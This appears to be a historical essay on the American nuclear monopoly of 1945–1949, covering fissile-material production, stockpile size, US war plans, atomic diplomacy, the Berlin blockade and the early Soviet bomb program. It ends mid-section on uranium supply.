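# The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949: how lead, speed and offense dominance interacted

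## What was the American nuclear monopoly?

The American nuclear monopoly was the period of four years and six weeks in which only the United States had atomic bombs. It began on 16 July 1945, when American scientists exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert (the Trinity test), and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. In August 1945, the United States used the bomb on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. During the rest of the monopoly, the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union broke down and the Cold War began.

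### How an atomic bomb works

The bomb draws its energy from the nuclei of heavy atoms. When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in a nucleus, hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, that nucleus can split into two pieces of roughly equal size, a process called fission. The pieces fly apart with a great deal of energy, along with a few neutrons that can split other nuclei. A single fission is still far too small to matter. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one fission and a useful explosion at more than twenty powers of ten. A chain reaction can close that gap by repeated doubling. If every fission causes two more, 67 doublings multiply the number of fissions by more than twenty powers of ten.

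A bomb has to use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat pushes the metal apart before much of it has split. If the lump of metal is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface and the reaction stops. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass, and in 1941 nobody knew it well. The British MAUD Committee estimated ten kilograms of uranium-235. A few months later, an American committee gave only a range of two to a hundred kilograms, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history.

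Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. A bomb therefore needs either uranium with a much higher share of uranium-235 or plutonium, an artificial element that fissions even more readily. Making these fissile materials was most of the work of building a bomb.

### Two routes to fissile material

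Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Ordinary chemistry can't separate it from uranium-238, because the two isotopes (forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons) are chemically identical. Engineers had to sort them by their slight difference in weight. A laboratory instrument of 1940, the mass spectrometer, could do this by sending a beam of charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more. Gosling gives the output of a single machine as one gram in 27,000 years, so ten kilograms would take 270 million years.

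The Manhattan Project, the wartime Anglo-American program to build the bomb, enriched uranium in three plants run in series at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Wellerstein's article *The Manhattan Project* gives the figures for each step. A thermal plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.86 percent. A gaseous diffusion plant, which repeatedly forced uranium gas through porous barriers, then raised it to 23 percent. Finally, an electromagnetic plant, which used the principle of the mass spectrometer on an industrial scale, raised it to an average of 84 percent.

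Plutonium is made from uranium-238, the isotope that enrichment discards. A uranium-238 atom that absorbs a neutron decays over a few days into plutonium-239. The neutrons come from a reactor, in which lumps of natural uranium sit in a lattice of very pure graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split the scarce uranium-235 atoms and so sustains a controlled chain reaction without enrichment. Workers then dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium chemically, which is possible because it is a different element from uranium. This made plutonium the cheaper route to a bomb. Ord estimates that the uranium-235 bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb and that the uranium process yielded fewer weapons.

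Producing plutonium for a bomb was still a huge undertaking. At Hanford, in Washington State, the uranium fuel was so radioactive that operators handled it by remote control, and each ton yielded 225 grams of plutonium. A bomb of the Nagasaki type contained about six kilograms, so making one required dissolving about 28 tons of uranium.

The two materials also called for different bombs. Uranium-235 works in a gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of the metal down a barrel into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. Reactor plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces had met. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, discovered this in 1944 and reorganized around implosion, in which a sphere of shaped explosive charges squeezes a ball of plutonium to more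 than twice its normal density. They tested implosion at Trinity before it was used in combat. They trusted the gun design enough to let it be dropped on Hiroshima untested, and they had no uranium-235 to spare for a test anyway.

### Why the plants were harder than the physics

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fuel for the bombs. In Ord's breakdown, the fuel plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took 60 and 20 percent of the budget, while all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, took 8 percent. About two thirds of the spending went on construction. The project employed some 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and because turnover was high, around 500,000 worked on it in total. Wellerstein calls the fuel the "key chokepoint" in the development of nuclear weapons, then and since.

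The wartime record of the other powers fits this. In 1941 the British understood the bomb better than the Americans did, and their report persuaded Washington to take it seriously. But Britain could not spare the resources to build the plants while it was fighting for survival, and it eventually sent its scientists to America. German army officials reviewed the question early in 1942. By Wellerstein's account, they judged a bomb feasible but declined to fund one because they expected the war to end before it was ready.

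Measuring the effort in money understates the difficulty of the science, as Ord warns. First-rate physicists were scarce, and no budget could produce more of them in six years. Ord doubts that implosion would have worked in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also puts more weight than Wellerstein does on German scientific mistakes. German physicists measured the quality of graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and never found the error. This left them dependent on heavy water, a much rarer substance that does the same job in a reactor.

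The physics was hard to discover, but much easier for a second country to learn once another had discovered it. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production in general terms but left out implosion. Soviet physicists could learn from it which routes had worked, but they still had no reactor or plutonium.

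### From the Manhattan Project to the Soviet test

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| July 1941 | The MAUD report concludes that a bomb is feasible |
| August–September 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District; Leslie Groves, an army engineer, takes command |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
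| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts up |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control at the United Nations |
| 31 December 1946 | The Soviet Union abstains in the vote on the plan |
| 1 January 1947 | A civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the army |
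| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test |

The United States bombed Hiroshima just under three years after Groves's appointment. Wellerstein notes that this is still the fastest any nuclear weapons program has produced a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, though its program had begun during the war.

### The two allies in August 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union ended the war as allies, but they already distrusted each other. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the growth of mistrust to early 1945, some months before the bomb existed. The bomb then made the Americans less accommodating. President Truman learned of the Trinity test result at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and Gosling writes that he immediately took a harder line against Stalin's demands in Turkey and the Mediterranean. On 24 July Truman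 told Stalin, without an interpreter, that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin, who had known of the project through his spies since 1942, replied casually that he hoped it would serve well against Japan. On 26 July the Western powers and China issued their final warning to Japan without first telling the Soviets.

The two countries came out of the war in opposite economic condition. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts American GDP in 1944 at nearly twice its 1938 level. The bomb program had cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, reports that the Soviet Union lost 25 percent of its prewar physical wealth, while the United States lost none, and that 26.6 million more Soviet citizens died than would have in peacetime. The death toll is uncertain because demographers infer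 it from the gap between the expected population and the one they find, and the censuses before and after the war were twenty years apart. Even so, it implies that about one in eight of the Soviet citizens alive at the German invasion died because of the war.

Harrison's earlier study gives a reason for caution about assuming that those losses would long delay a Soviet bomb, though an American at the time might reasonably have assumed it. The Soviet Union was already poor before the war, with an income per head about 40 percent of Germany's, and by every precedent its economy should have collapsed under the attack of 1941. It held, and the government mobilized resources on the scale of a much richer country. A state that could do that might also manage one very expensive project while much of the country was in ruins.

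Nor did the Americans hold every advantage. Their army was going home, while Soviet troops stood in eastern Europe.

### Lead, speed and offense dominance

A lead is the time by which one side is ahead. The *nominal lead* runs from the leader's first working weapon to the rival's, here from the Trinity test to the Soviet test of August 1949. The *usable lead* is the period when the leader has enough deliverable weapons to decide a war and the rival cannot retaliate in kind.

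The two can differ at both ends. The Manhattan Project had produced three bombs by the summer of 1945, and by 9 August it had exploded all three. On the day Japan surrendered, then, the United States had its monopoly and hardly any bombs, and whatever usable lead it was going to enjoy had yet to begin. At the other end, one successful test does not give a country an arsenal or the aircraft to carry it, so a usable lead could outlast the nominal one. Put as a subtraction:

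usable lead = date when the rival can retaliate − date when the leader can decide a war

If the leader builds slowly enough, the result is zero or less, however early its first test was.

*Speed* covers both of those dates. It means how fast the rival moves towards its first bomb and how fast the leader moves from its first bomb to a large stockpile. The leader's speed is easy to overlook. In September 1945 Groves shut Oak Ridge's thermal plant and put part of the electromagnetic plant on standby, and one of Hanford's two chemical separation areas also closed. Some of these cuts made technical sense, because the improved diffusion plant could now feed the last stage of enrichment directly. But this was now a peacetime program, and Gosling describes Groves struggling through 1946 to keep its priority high.

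*Offense dominance* is a condition in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. At Hiroshima, one bomb from one aircraft devastated five square miles and killed 70,000 people outright, and the death toll reached 140,000 by the end of the year. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused about 100,000 casualties but took hundreds of bombers. Needing so few aircraft undermined air defense, which had always worked by attrition. A defender who shoots down one bomber in ten will reduce an air force to about a third of its size over ten raids. If each bomber carries an atomic bomb to a different city, the same defender loses nine in ten of the targeted cities on the first day.

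Hiroshima is a somewhat favorable example for the attacker, since Japan was close to defeat. Three days later, the pilot Charles Sweeney made three passes over his primary target, the arsenal at Kokura, but met cloud and anti-aircraft fire and turned to Nagasaki with enough fuel for only one bombing run. While the monopoly lasted, only the United States could gain from a nuclear first strike, because the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons.

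### Preventive war and pre-emption

The difference between preventive war and pre-emption is important for this period, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A state starts a *preventive war* to stop a rival from becoming stronger in the years ahead. *Pre-emption* is a response to an attack that the state believes is imminent, within days or hours.

During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for the German nuclear program, although Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Their reasoning was preventive, but they were already at war with Germany for other reasons. An American attack on the Soviet Union in 1946 or 1948 to keep it from getting the bomb would have been preventive war in the full sense. It could not have pre-empted an atomic attack, because the Soviet Union was not yet able to launch one. An American government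 might have claimed to be pre-empting a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but it would have needed evidence that an invasion was coming.

### Neither an agreement nor a war

A state that alone holds a decisive weapon, and knows its rival will eventually have one, has two obvious ways to avoid facing an armed rival. It can trade away its monopoly, while it is still worth something, for a ban that binds everyone, or it can use the monopoly to stop the rival by force.

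International control was official American policy in 1946, and the United States offered a plan to give an international body powers to inspect or own atomic facilities everywhere. Zaidi and Dafoe stress how unusual it is for influential people in a state with such a monopoly to consider seriously giving it up. They also think the plan failed for so many separate reasons that removing any one would probably not have saved it. If they are right, it is less surprising that no agreement was reached but more surprising that no war followed, because a peaceful settlement was out of reach by early 1947, with more than two years of the monopoly left.

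In practice, Washington kept its bombs, developed more, and continued what Gosling calls "token debate" on its plan into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

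## What could the United States do with its monopoly?

For most of the monopoly, the United States had far fewer atomic bombs than its war planners thought. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists the official totals and the number of bombs built each year.

| Year | Bombs in stock, official count | Built during the year | Combined yield (megatons) | Unofficial year-end estimate |
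| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |

The last column comes from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Its figures for 1947 and 1948 are more than double the official ones, but the whole column is derived from the official count. Each figure is the midpoint between two successive official figures, rounded up where necessary: 32 comes from 13 and 50, and 110 from 50 and 170. Whoever compiled the table evidently took the official totals for mid-year figures and interpolated to December.

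There is some reason to think the stockpile figures are for June. Later totals from the Department of Energy are for the end of the government's fiscal year, which in the 1940s fell on 30 June. The 1993 release gives no date within the year, and its 1945 figure can't be for June, because the first bomb was not ready until July. If the other figures are for June, the United States had 13 bombs in the middle of 1947, perhaps thirty at the end of that year, 50 when the Berlin blockade began in June 1948, and 170 two months before the Soviet test. The growth came late whichever date is right, since the total rose by only four bombs between the 1946 and 1947 figures.

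### From the stockpile to a Soviet city

Fissile material was the first constraint. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that in 1946 the country had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that a bomb needs, and that technical trouble threatened for a time to close at least part of Hanford. Hanford also supplied the polonium for the initiator, a small neutron source that starts the chain reaction at the right moment. Polonium loses half its strength every 138 days, so a long shutdown would eventually have also disabled bombs already in storage. Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, and someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Military planners thought it would take about four hundred bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

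The existing bombs also had to be assembled before they could be loaded. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019), a study of why non-nuclear states confront nuclear ones, reports that in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. In mid-1948 all the teams together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs in stock would have taken 25 days.

Aircraft were another constraint. The early bombs weighed about 10,000 pounds, and until mid-1948 only the B-29 could carry them. The air force had about thirty to thirty-five B-29s modified to do so, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. They could not fly from there to the Soviet Union and back, so an atomic attack depended on airfields in other countries, especially Britain. The B-36, which began to enter service in June 1948, could fly from the United States over the Arctic, but for the rest of the monopoly the air force had few B-36s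 and its crews had little experience with them.

In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber force, and ordered a simulated attack. None of the crews hit the target. Over 303 bombing runs the circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs fall, was 10,100 feet. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima destroyed five square miles, the area of a circle with a radius of about 6,700 feet. If the misses scattered in the usual bell-shaped pattern, about three in four such bombs would have landed too far away to destroy their targets. The crews also had poor information about where Soviet industry was, and no fighters to escort them.

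For three years it was also unclear whether the president would allow an atomic attack. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and still hoped for international control. In September 1948 he approved NSC 30, a policy paper that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons. He told James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, that he prayed he would never have to order their use, but would do so if necessary.

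### Planning without the numbers

Few of the officers who wrote the war plans knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes the first joint plan, drawn up in 1946. If the Soviet Union attacked an American ally on its borders, B-29s flying from Britain, Italy, India and China would drop 196 atomic bombs on twenty Soviet cities. According to the magazine, the entire stockpile at the time was nine bombs. That is the official figure for 1946, and the number would have been lower early in the year. Without a reliable figure, the planners assumed the bombs would be available. On the interpolated figures, the United States did not have 196 bombs until around the time of the first Soviet test.

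The size of the American stockpile was still secret in 1949. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a speech from that year by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only the commissioners, some senior officers and a few others could answer.

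American secrecy about the number of bombs may have misled the Pentagon more than the Kremlin. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Avey quotes, concludes that Soviet intelligence supplied accurate information about the size of the stockpile.

### Trojan

Military planners did not regard the bomb as a revolution in warfare. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows how closely they modeled their plans on the bombing campaigns against Germany and Japan. They wanted to destroy the refineries, factories and railways that supplied the enemy's army, and expected the enemy to lose the will to fight once it had lost the means. The targets in Pincher, a 1946 plan, were mostly the kinds of industry that Allied bombers had attacked in the war. Planners knew that bombing industry in cities would kill a great many civilians, and they counted this as a bonus. In a 1948 plan called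 Crankshaft, they discussed attacking the population directly to break its will, but drew back because they did not think anyone understood well enough how killing civilians affected morale.

Halfmoon, also from 1948, shows how they expected a war to go. The Red Army invades western Europe. The Allied troops in Germany, heavily outnumbered, fall back to the Rhine, resist there as long as they can, and then evacuate through French and Italian ports. About fifteen days into the war, American bombers start an atomic offensive from Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. The navy blockades Soviet ports. At an unspecified later date, an American army lands and retakes the continent.

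In early 1949 the planners expanded Halfmoon and renamed it Trojan. Unlike the earlier plans, Trojan had a detailed list of targets. The planners intended to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 industrial centers, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The first strike, on the ninth day of the war, would use 25 bombs.

Trojan called for 133 bombs, and the stockpile was at last about that size. The United States probably had some 110 bombs at the start of 1949 and passed 133 in the spring, so any usable lead was only just beginning. Even then, it would have struggled to carry out the plan on time. Strategic Air Command expected to finish the atomic attacks in about thirty days, but at the assembly rate of mid-1948, preparing 133 bombs would have taken 67 days, and preparing the 25 for the first strike would have taken thirteen. The assembly teams may well have become faster by 1949, but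 they would have had to more than double their pace to meet the timetable.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948, with Berlin under blockade, Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what such an offensive would achieve. The chiefs gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) answered on 12 May 1949 in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*.

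Their instructions excluded the hardest part of the problem, which was delivering the bombs. They had to assume that every bomb in the plan reached its target area, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. They also had to accept the available intelligence, which had a major gap. The Joint Intelligence Committee's estimate of how the Soviet campaigns would unfold could not allow for atomic bombing, because nobody had told the committee when the attacks would come or how large they would be.

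Harmon and colleagues also assumed a circular error probable of 3,000 feet, less than a third of what LeMay's crews had achieved. With that accuracy and the same bell-shaped scatter, about 97% of bombs would land within 6,700 feet of the aiming point, compared with about a quarter at the accuracy of LeMay's crews.

On these favorable assumptions, the officers expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet Union could repair the damage unless further attacks prevented it. The oil industry would suffer severely, and high-grade aviation fuel would soon run short. As many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the seventy cities would die, and there would be another 4 million casualties.

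They did not expect the bombing by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken its leaders' control over the population. They thought it would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and make them more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, and would weaken only later, as they ran out of fuel and replacement equipment.

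The predicted death toll makes this easier to believe, because it is about a tenth of Harrison's figure for Soviet losses in the Second World War, which had not brought down the state. But those deaths were spread over four years, and the bombing would take a month. When the Joint Chiefs reviewed the report in July 1949, they noted that so much destruction in so short a time should slow the Soviet recovery considerably. They accepted the conclusions in general but described the psychological ones as informed opinion on a controversial subject, which seems fair. The officers had read widely about Russian history and interviewed experts, but nobody could tell them how a country would react to 133 atomic bombs. The only precedent was Japan, which had surrendered after two but had already been close to defeat.

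The committee's assumptions about delivery and accuracy all favored the bombers, and an air force general led it, although four of its six members came from the army and navy, which could have been biased because they were competing with the air force for money. The officers still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort. They expected its early use to save many Allied lives and urged the government to prepare to deliver as many bombs as it could.

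### The Red Army and Soviet air defenses

The Soviet army was the main counterweight to the bomb. Avey puts it at 175 divisions, which could grow to 320 within thirty days of mobilization. Of the 175, between 30 and 35 were in eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster only about ten divisions to meet an attack.

Counting divisions overstates the gap. Most Soviet divisions were below full strength, and in 1948 American intelligence rated their combat power at half to two thirds that of American divisions. Even at that rate, the forward Soviet divisions were equivalent to 15 to 23 American ones, against ten, before any reinforcements arrived from the Soviet Union. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviets could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six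 months. Other estimates were as short as two months. Avey accepts that some of these estimates overstated Soviet capabilities, but not by enough to make western Europe defensible.

The United States could devastate Soviet cities and the Soviet Union could occupy western Europe, and neither could prevent the other's attack. American officials feared that control of Europe's industry would make the Soviet Union strong enough to threaten the United States itself. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that by 1950 planners in both countries expected much the same war, though his evidence for the Soviet side is fragmentary. They thought that American bombing would not win the war, that the Soviets would drive the Americans off the continent, and that campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the outcome.

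It is hard to know how many American bombers would have got through. Soviet military plans of late 1946 and early 1947 already included repelling an atomic air attack. On 30 June 1948, six days after the Berlin blockade became complete, the Politburo approved new anti-aircraft forces, particularly to defend Moscow. During these years the Soviets also improved their interceptors and early-warning radar, began research on anti-aircraft missiles, and looked at ways to attack the airfields American bombers would use.

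The 1946 plan had allowed for losing up to 35 percent of the bombers. If Trojan's force had lost that share on the way in, 86 of its 133 bombs would have arrived. Nobody in Washington had a firm estimate of the likely losses. At the end of July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the Joint Chiefs were still waiting for the delivery study that Harmon's officers had been told to leave to others.

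### London, September 1945

Even if the bomb could not win a war, it might still have helped in negotiations. The first test came a month after Hiroshima, when the Allied foreign ministers met in London to discuss the peace settlement. There, US Secretary of State James Byrnes negotiated with Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov.

According to Holloway, the Americans hoped that the Soviets would now be more willing to compromise. Molotov was less willing, and the conference ended without agreement. Avey adds that Molotov took a hard line to show that nuclear weapons did not intimidate his government. In a letter to Molotov and three other Soviet leaders that December, Stalin called the policy one of "tenacity and steadfastness".

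The London conference is a limited test of atomic diplomacy. Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so the conference shows only that the bomb's existence was not enough to win concessions. Molotov might have been just as stubborn without it, and an open threat might have worked better or worse. Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

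The Soviets did back down elsewhere. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. Eleven days after the request, the Soviet command forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline of March 1946 but had left by May. In August 1946 Moscow demanded a new treaty on the Turkish Straits and moved some forces into the region, then stopped pressing the demand.

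Political scientists distinguish between *deterrence*, keeping an opponent from doing something, and *compellence*, making him change what he is already doing. Hokkaido and the Turkish Straits look like cases of deterrence, while Iran is closer to compellence because Soviet troops were already there and had to leave. But the bomb was only one of several influences. Iran took its case to the United Nations with American support, Turkey had British and American backing, and the Soviet Union was recovering from a ruinous war. Stalin also cared less about these places than about Germany.

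### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to create a West German state out of their occupation zones and announced a new currency there. Stalin took this to mean that most of Germany, with its industry, would join a bloc directed against him. By 24 June Soviet forces had cut all road, rail and river traffic between the Western zones and the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

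The monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and non-nuclear states have often fought nuclear ones. By one count that Avey cites, sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 were between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one, and nineteen were between states without nuclear weapons. Avey argues that a state without the bomb can challenge one that has it, provided that it never becomes so dangerous that using the bomb against it seems worthwhile. A state with a powerful army has to be especially careful, because its opponent has more to fear from it and fewer other ways of stopping it. On this view, the Soviet Union could challenge the United States in Berlin, but only within tight limits.

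Soviet conduct during the blockade fits that account well. Soviet officials began with minor harassment in the spring and watched how the West responded. They chose an isolated city, where the Americans would have to make the first military move, and they made no preparations for a wider war. They also left the airlift alone. They could have jammed the radar that guided it, but Soviet officers went on helping to manage the air traffic into Berlin. They let food and coal into the western sectors from the Soviet zone, and an American intelligence report of October 1948 found that trade with the East still met the great majority of those sectors' needs. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign ministers. The Soviets confirmed Western access to the city at that meeting, and the Western powers went ahead with creating a West German state.

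Avey admits he has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders were considering an American nuclear response when they made these decisions. Their caution has other possible explanations. At the start, officials on both sides doubted that an airlift could supply the city, so Stalin had little reason to interfere with it. By the time the airlift was clearly working, shooting down American aircraft would have meant war with the world's largest economy, which was frightening even without atomic bombs. The trade with the western sectors continued partly for economic reasons and partly because the Soviets could not have sealed the city off completely.

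The Americans tried to use the bomb in the crisis once, in July 1948, when they announced that they were sending sixty B-29s to Britain. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in this period. These B-29s could not carry atomic bombs. Avey thinks Soviet leaders probably knew this, and he finds no sign that the bombers changed Soviet behavior. He argues that Stalin already expected the United States to use atomic bombs if war came, so he learned nothing new from the deployment. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it would also have counted in the theory's favor if Stalin had become more cautious after the bombers arrived.

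### Did the bomb restrain Stalin or harden him?

Avey's case for restraint relies largely on what Soviet leaders said in private. Stalin called the bomb "pow-er-ful", drawing out the syllables. In 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, later the foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff feared what the Americans could do to Soviet cities and industrial centers with only ten or fifteen bombs. After the Soviet test, Stalin remarked that if it had come a year or a year and a half later, the Americans might have "tested" a bomb on the Soviet Union. Memories recorded long afterwards are weak evidence of what anyone thought in 1948. The decision to strengthen Moscow's air defenses in the first week of the full blockade is stronger evidence, because it cost money at the time.

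The evidence that the bomb hardened Stalin comes mainly from negotiations and public statements. In September 1946 he told an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. He later explained that the Soviet government had deliberately given no sign that anything could intimidate it. The monopoly may also have made him more willing to risk blockading Berlin. The historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov argue that Stalin thought losing western Germany would be especially damaging while only the Americans had the bomb, and that he preferred a confrontation to accepting that loss.

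These two views are closer than they appear, and Holloway holds both. He concludes that the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. Avey quotes an earlier version of that judgment as the best description of Soviet behavior. Avey rejects both the claim that the monopoly encouraged Stalin to run risks and the claim that it hardly affected him. It is harder to determine how much of Stalin's caution was due to the bomb and how much to a general fear of war with the United States.

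Stalin's actions after the monopoly ended offer some evidence of whether it had restrained him. In September 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test, the Politburo told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack South Korea. By the end of January 1950, Stalin was willing to help him do it. The timing is consistent with such restraint, but Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, which freed the Chinese to support Kim. He points out that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until 28 December 1949, so Stalin can hardly have thought that the nuclear balance had changed much.

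The monopoly also affected American policy, and the evidence for this is less ambiguous. Holloway argues that the bomb made the Americans more confident and more willing to commit to defending others. In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty and promised to defend western Europe, even though its war planners expected to lose most of the region at the start of a war.

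## How did the Soviet Union build a bomb in four years?

The Soviet Union spent most of the four years before its first bomb test building the industry to make a few kilograms of plutonium. Until late 1946, the main obstacle was a shortage of uranium. In April 1949, chemists in the Ural Mountains made the first piece of Soviet plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams. By August they had made enough for a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested it on the 29th.

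### A laboratory of 74 people

*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reconstructs the program from documents and memoirs that Russians published after the Soviet collapse. Shamberg, an economist who had spent most of his career in the Soviet Union, knew some of the people involved. In his account, Soviet physics was strong before the war. Leningrad had Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles, and several later leaders of the bomb program had worked on it.

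Stalin at first dismissed his spies' reports of British and German work on atomic weapons, suspecting a trick to draw scarce resources away from the front. In November 1942, the State Defense Committee, which ran the war effort, nevertheless ordered uranium mining to begin, with a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. In February 1943 the committee set up an atomic project under Molotov, and Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, became its scientific director. He got the post because his old chief in Leningrad, Abram Ioffe, declined it on grounds of age and recommended him.

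Kurchatov settled on plutonium early. In a handwritten note of March 1943, he proposed making it in a natural-uranium reactor. This would avoid enrichment, but his experimental reactor alone needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium. At four tons of salts a year, the mines would have taken more than twelve years to supply that much.

In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, while the Manhattan Project was approaching its peak of 125,000. In a letter to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, Kurchatov called the state of the uranium work "completely unsatisfactory". He probably wrote it in the autumn of 1944. The Wilson Center's online archive lists the letter under September 1946, but the national effort he was asking for already existed by then, and he mentions no progress after 1944.

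That December, the State Defense Committee handed uranium mining to Beria's ministry, the NKVD, which also ran the prison camps. In April 1945 the mines still had no roads or housing, and they had only 565 workers. Donkeys, and occasionally camels, carried the ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

### First priority

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee to build the bomb, with Beria in charge. Every ministry had to follow the committee's orders. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, sat on it to make sure the project came first in the economic plan. A new agency, the First Chief Directorate, ran the mines, plants and institutes day to day, and other departments had no right to ask about its work. Its director, Boris Vannikov, had run munitions production during the war, and from 1946 he also headed the ministry of machine-building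 for agriculture, which had inherited many of the old munitions plants.

Beria replaced Molotov, whose management of the project had frustrated Kurchatov. Beria had organized mass arrests and deportations and had taken part in beating prisoners. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, later described him as the embodiment of evil in the country's modern history and as a first-class manager. Beria visited the sites, found out what was missing and had it delivered. He also punished people who fell behind, and everyone on the project knew they could end up in a camp.

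In November 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the Special Committee, wrote to Stalin to object to Beria's leadership. He said Beria was energetic and quick to see what mattered, but resembled a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa wanted scientists to lead the project and officials to follow their advice, and he asked to resign. He left the committee in December and lost the directorship of his institute in August 1946, but he was not imprisoned.

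Boris Chirkov, the NKVD colonel who ran the mines in Central Asia, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told him the Americans expected the Soviet Union to need ten to fifteen years to build a bomb. Stalin said that the Americans had only a few bombs themselves, but that in about five years they would have armed their air force with them and would want to dictate terms. The Soviet bomb had to be ready by then, he said, and Kurchatov had assured the Politburo that this was realistic if he could have uranium. If Chirkov remembered the conversation correctly, Stalin set his deadline by how fast he expected the American stockpile to grow, and he judged that growth well.

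### The Combined Development Trust

Britain and the United States were already trying to keep the world's uranium out of Soviet hands. In 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, they formed the Combined Development Trust, which bought rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. (A reactor can turn thorium into a fissile form of uranium.) The largest known source of rich ore was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The contract with its owners, described in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, covered about 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide, which contains roughly 1,300 metric tons of uranium.

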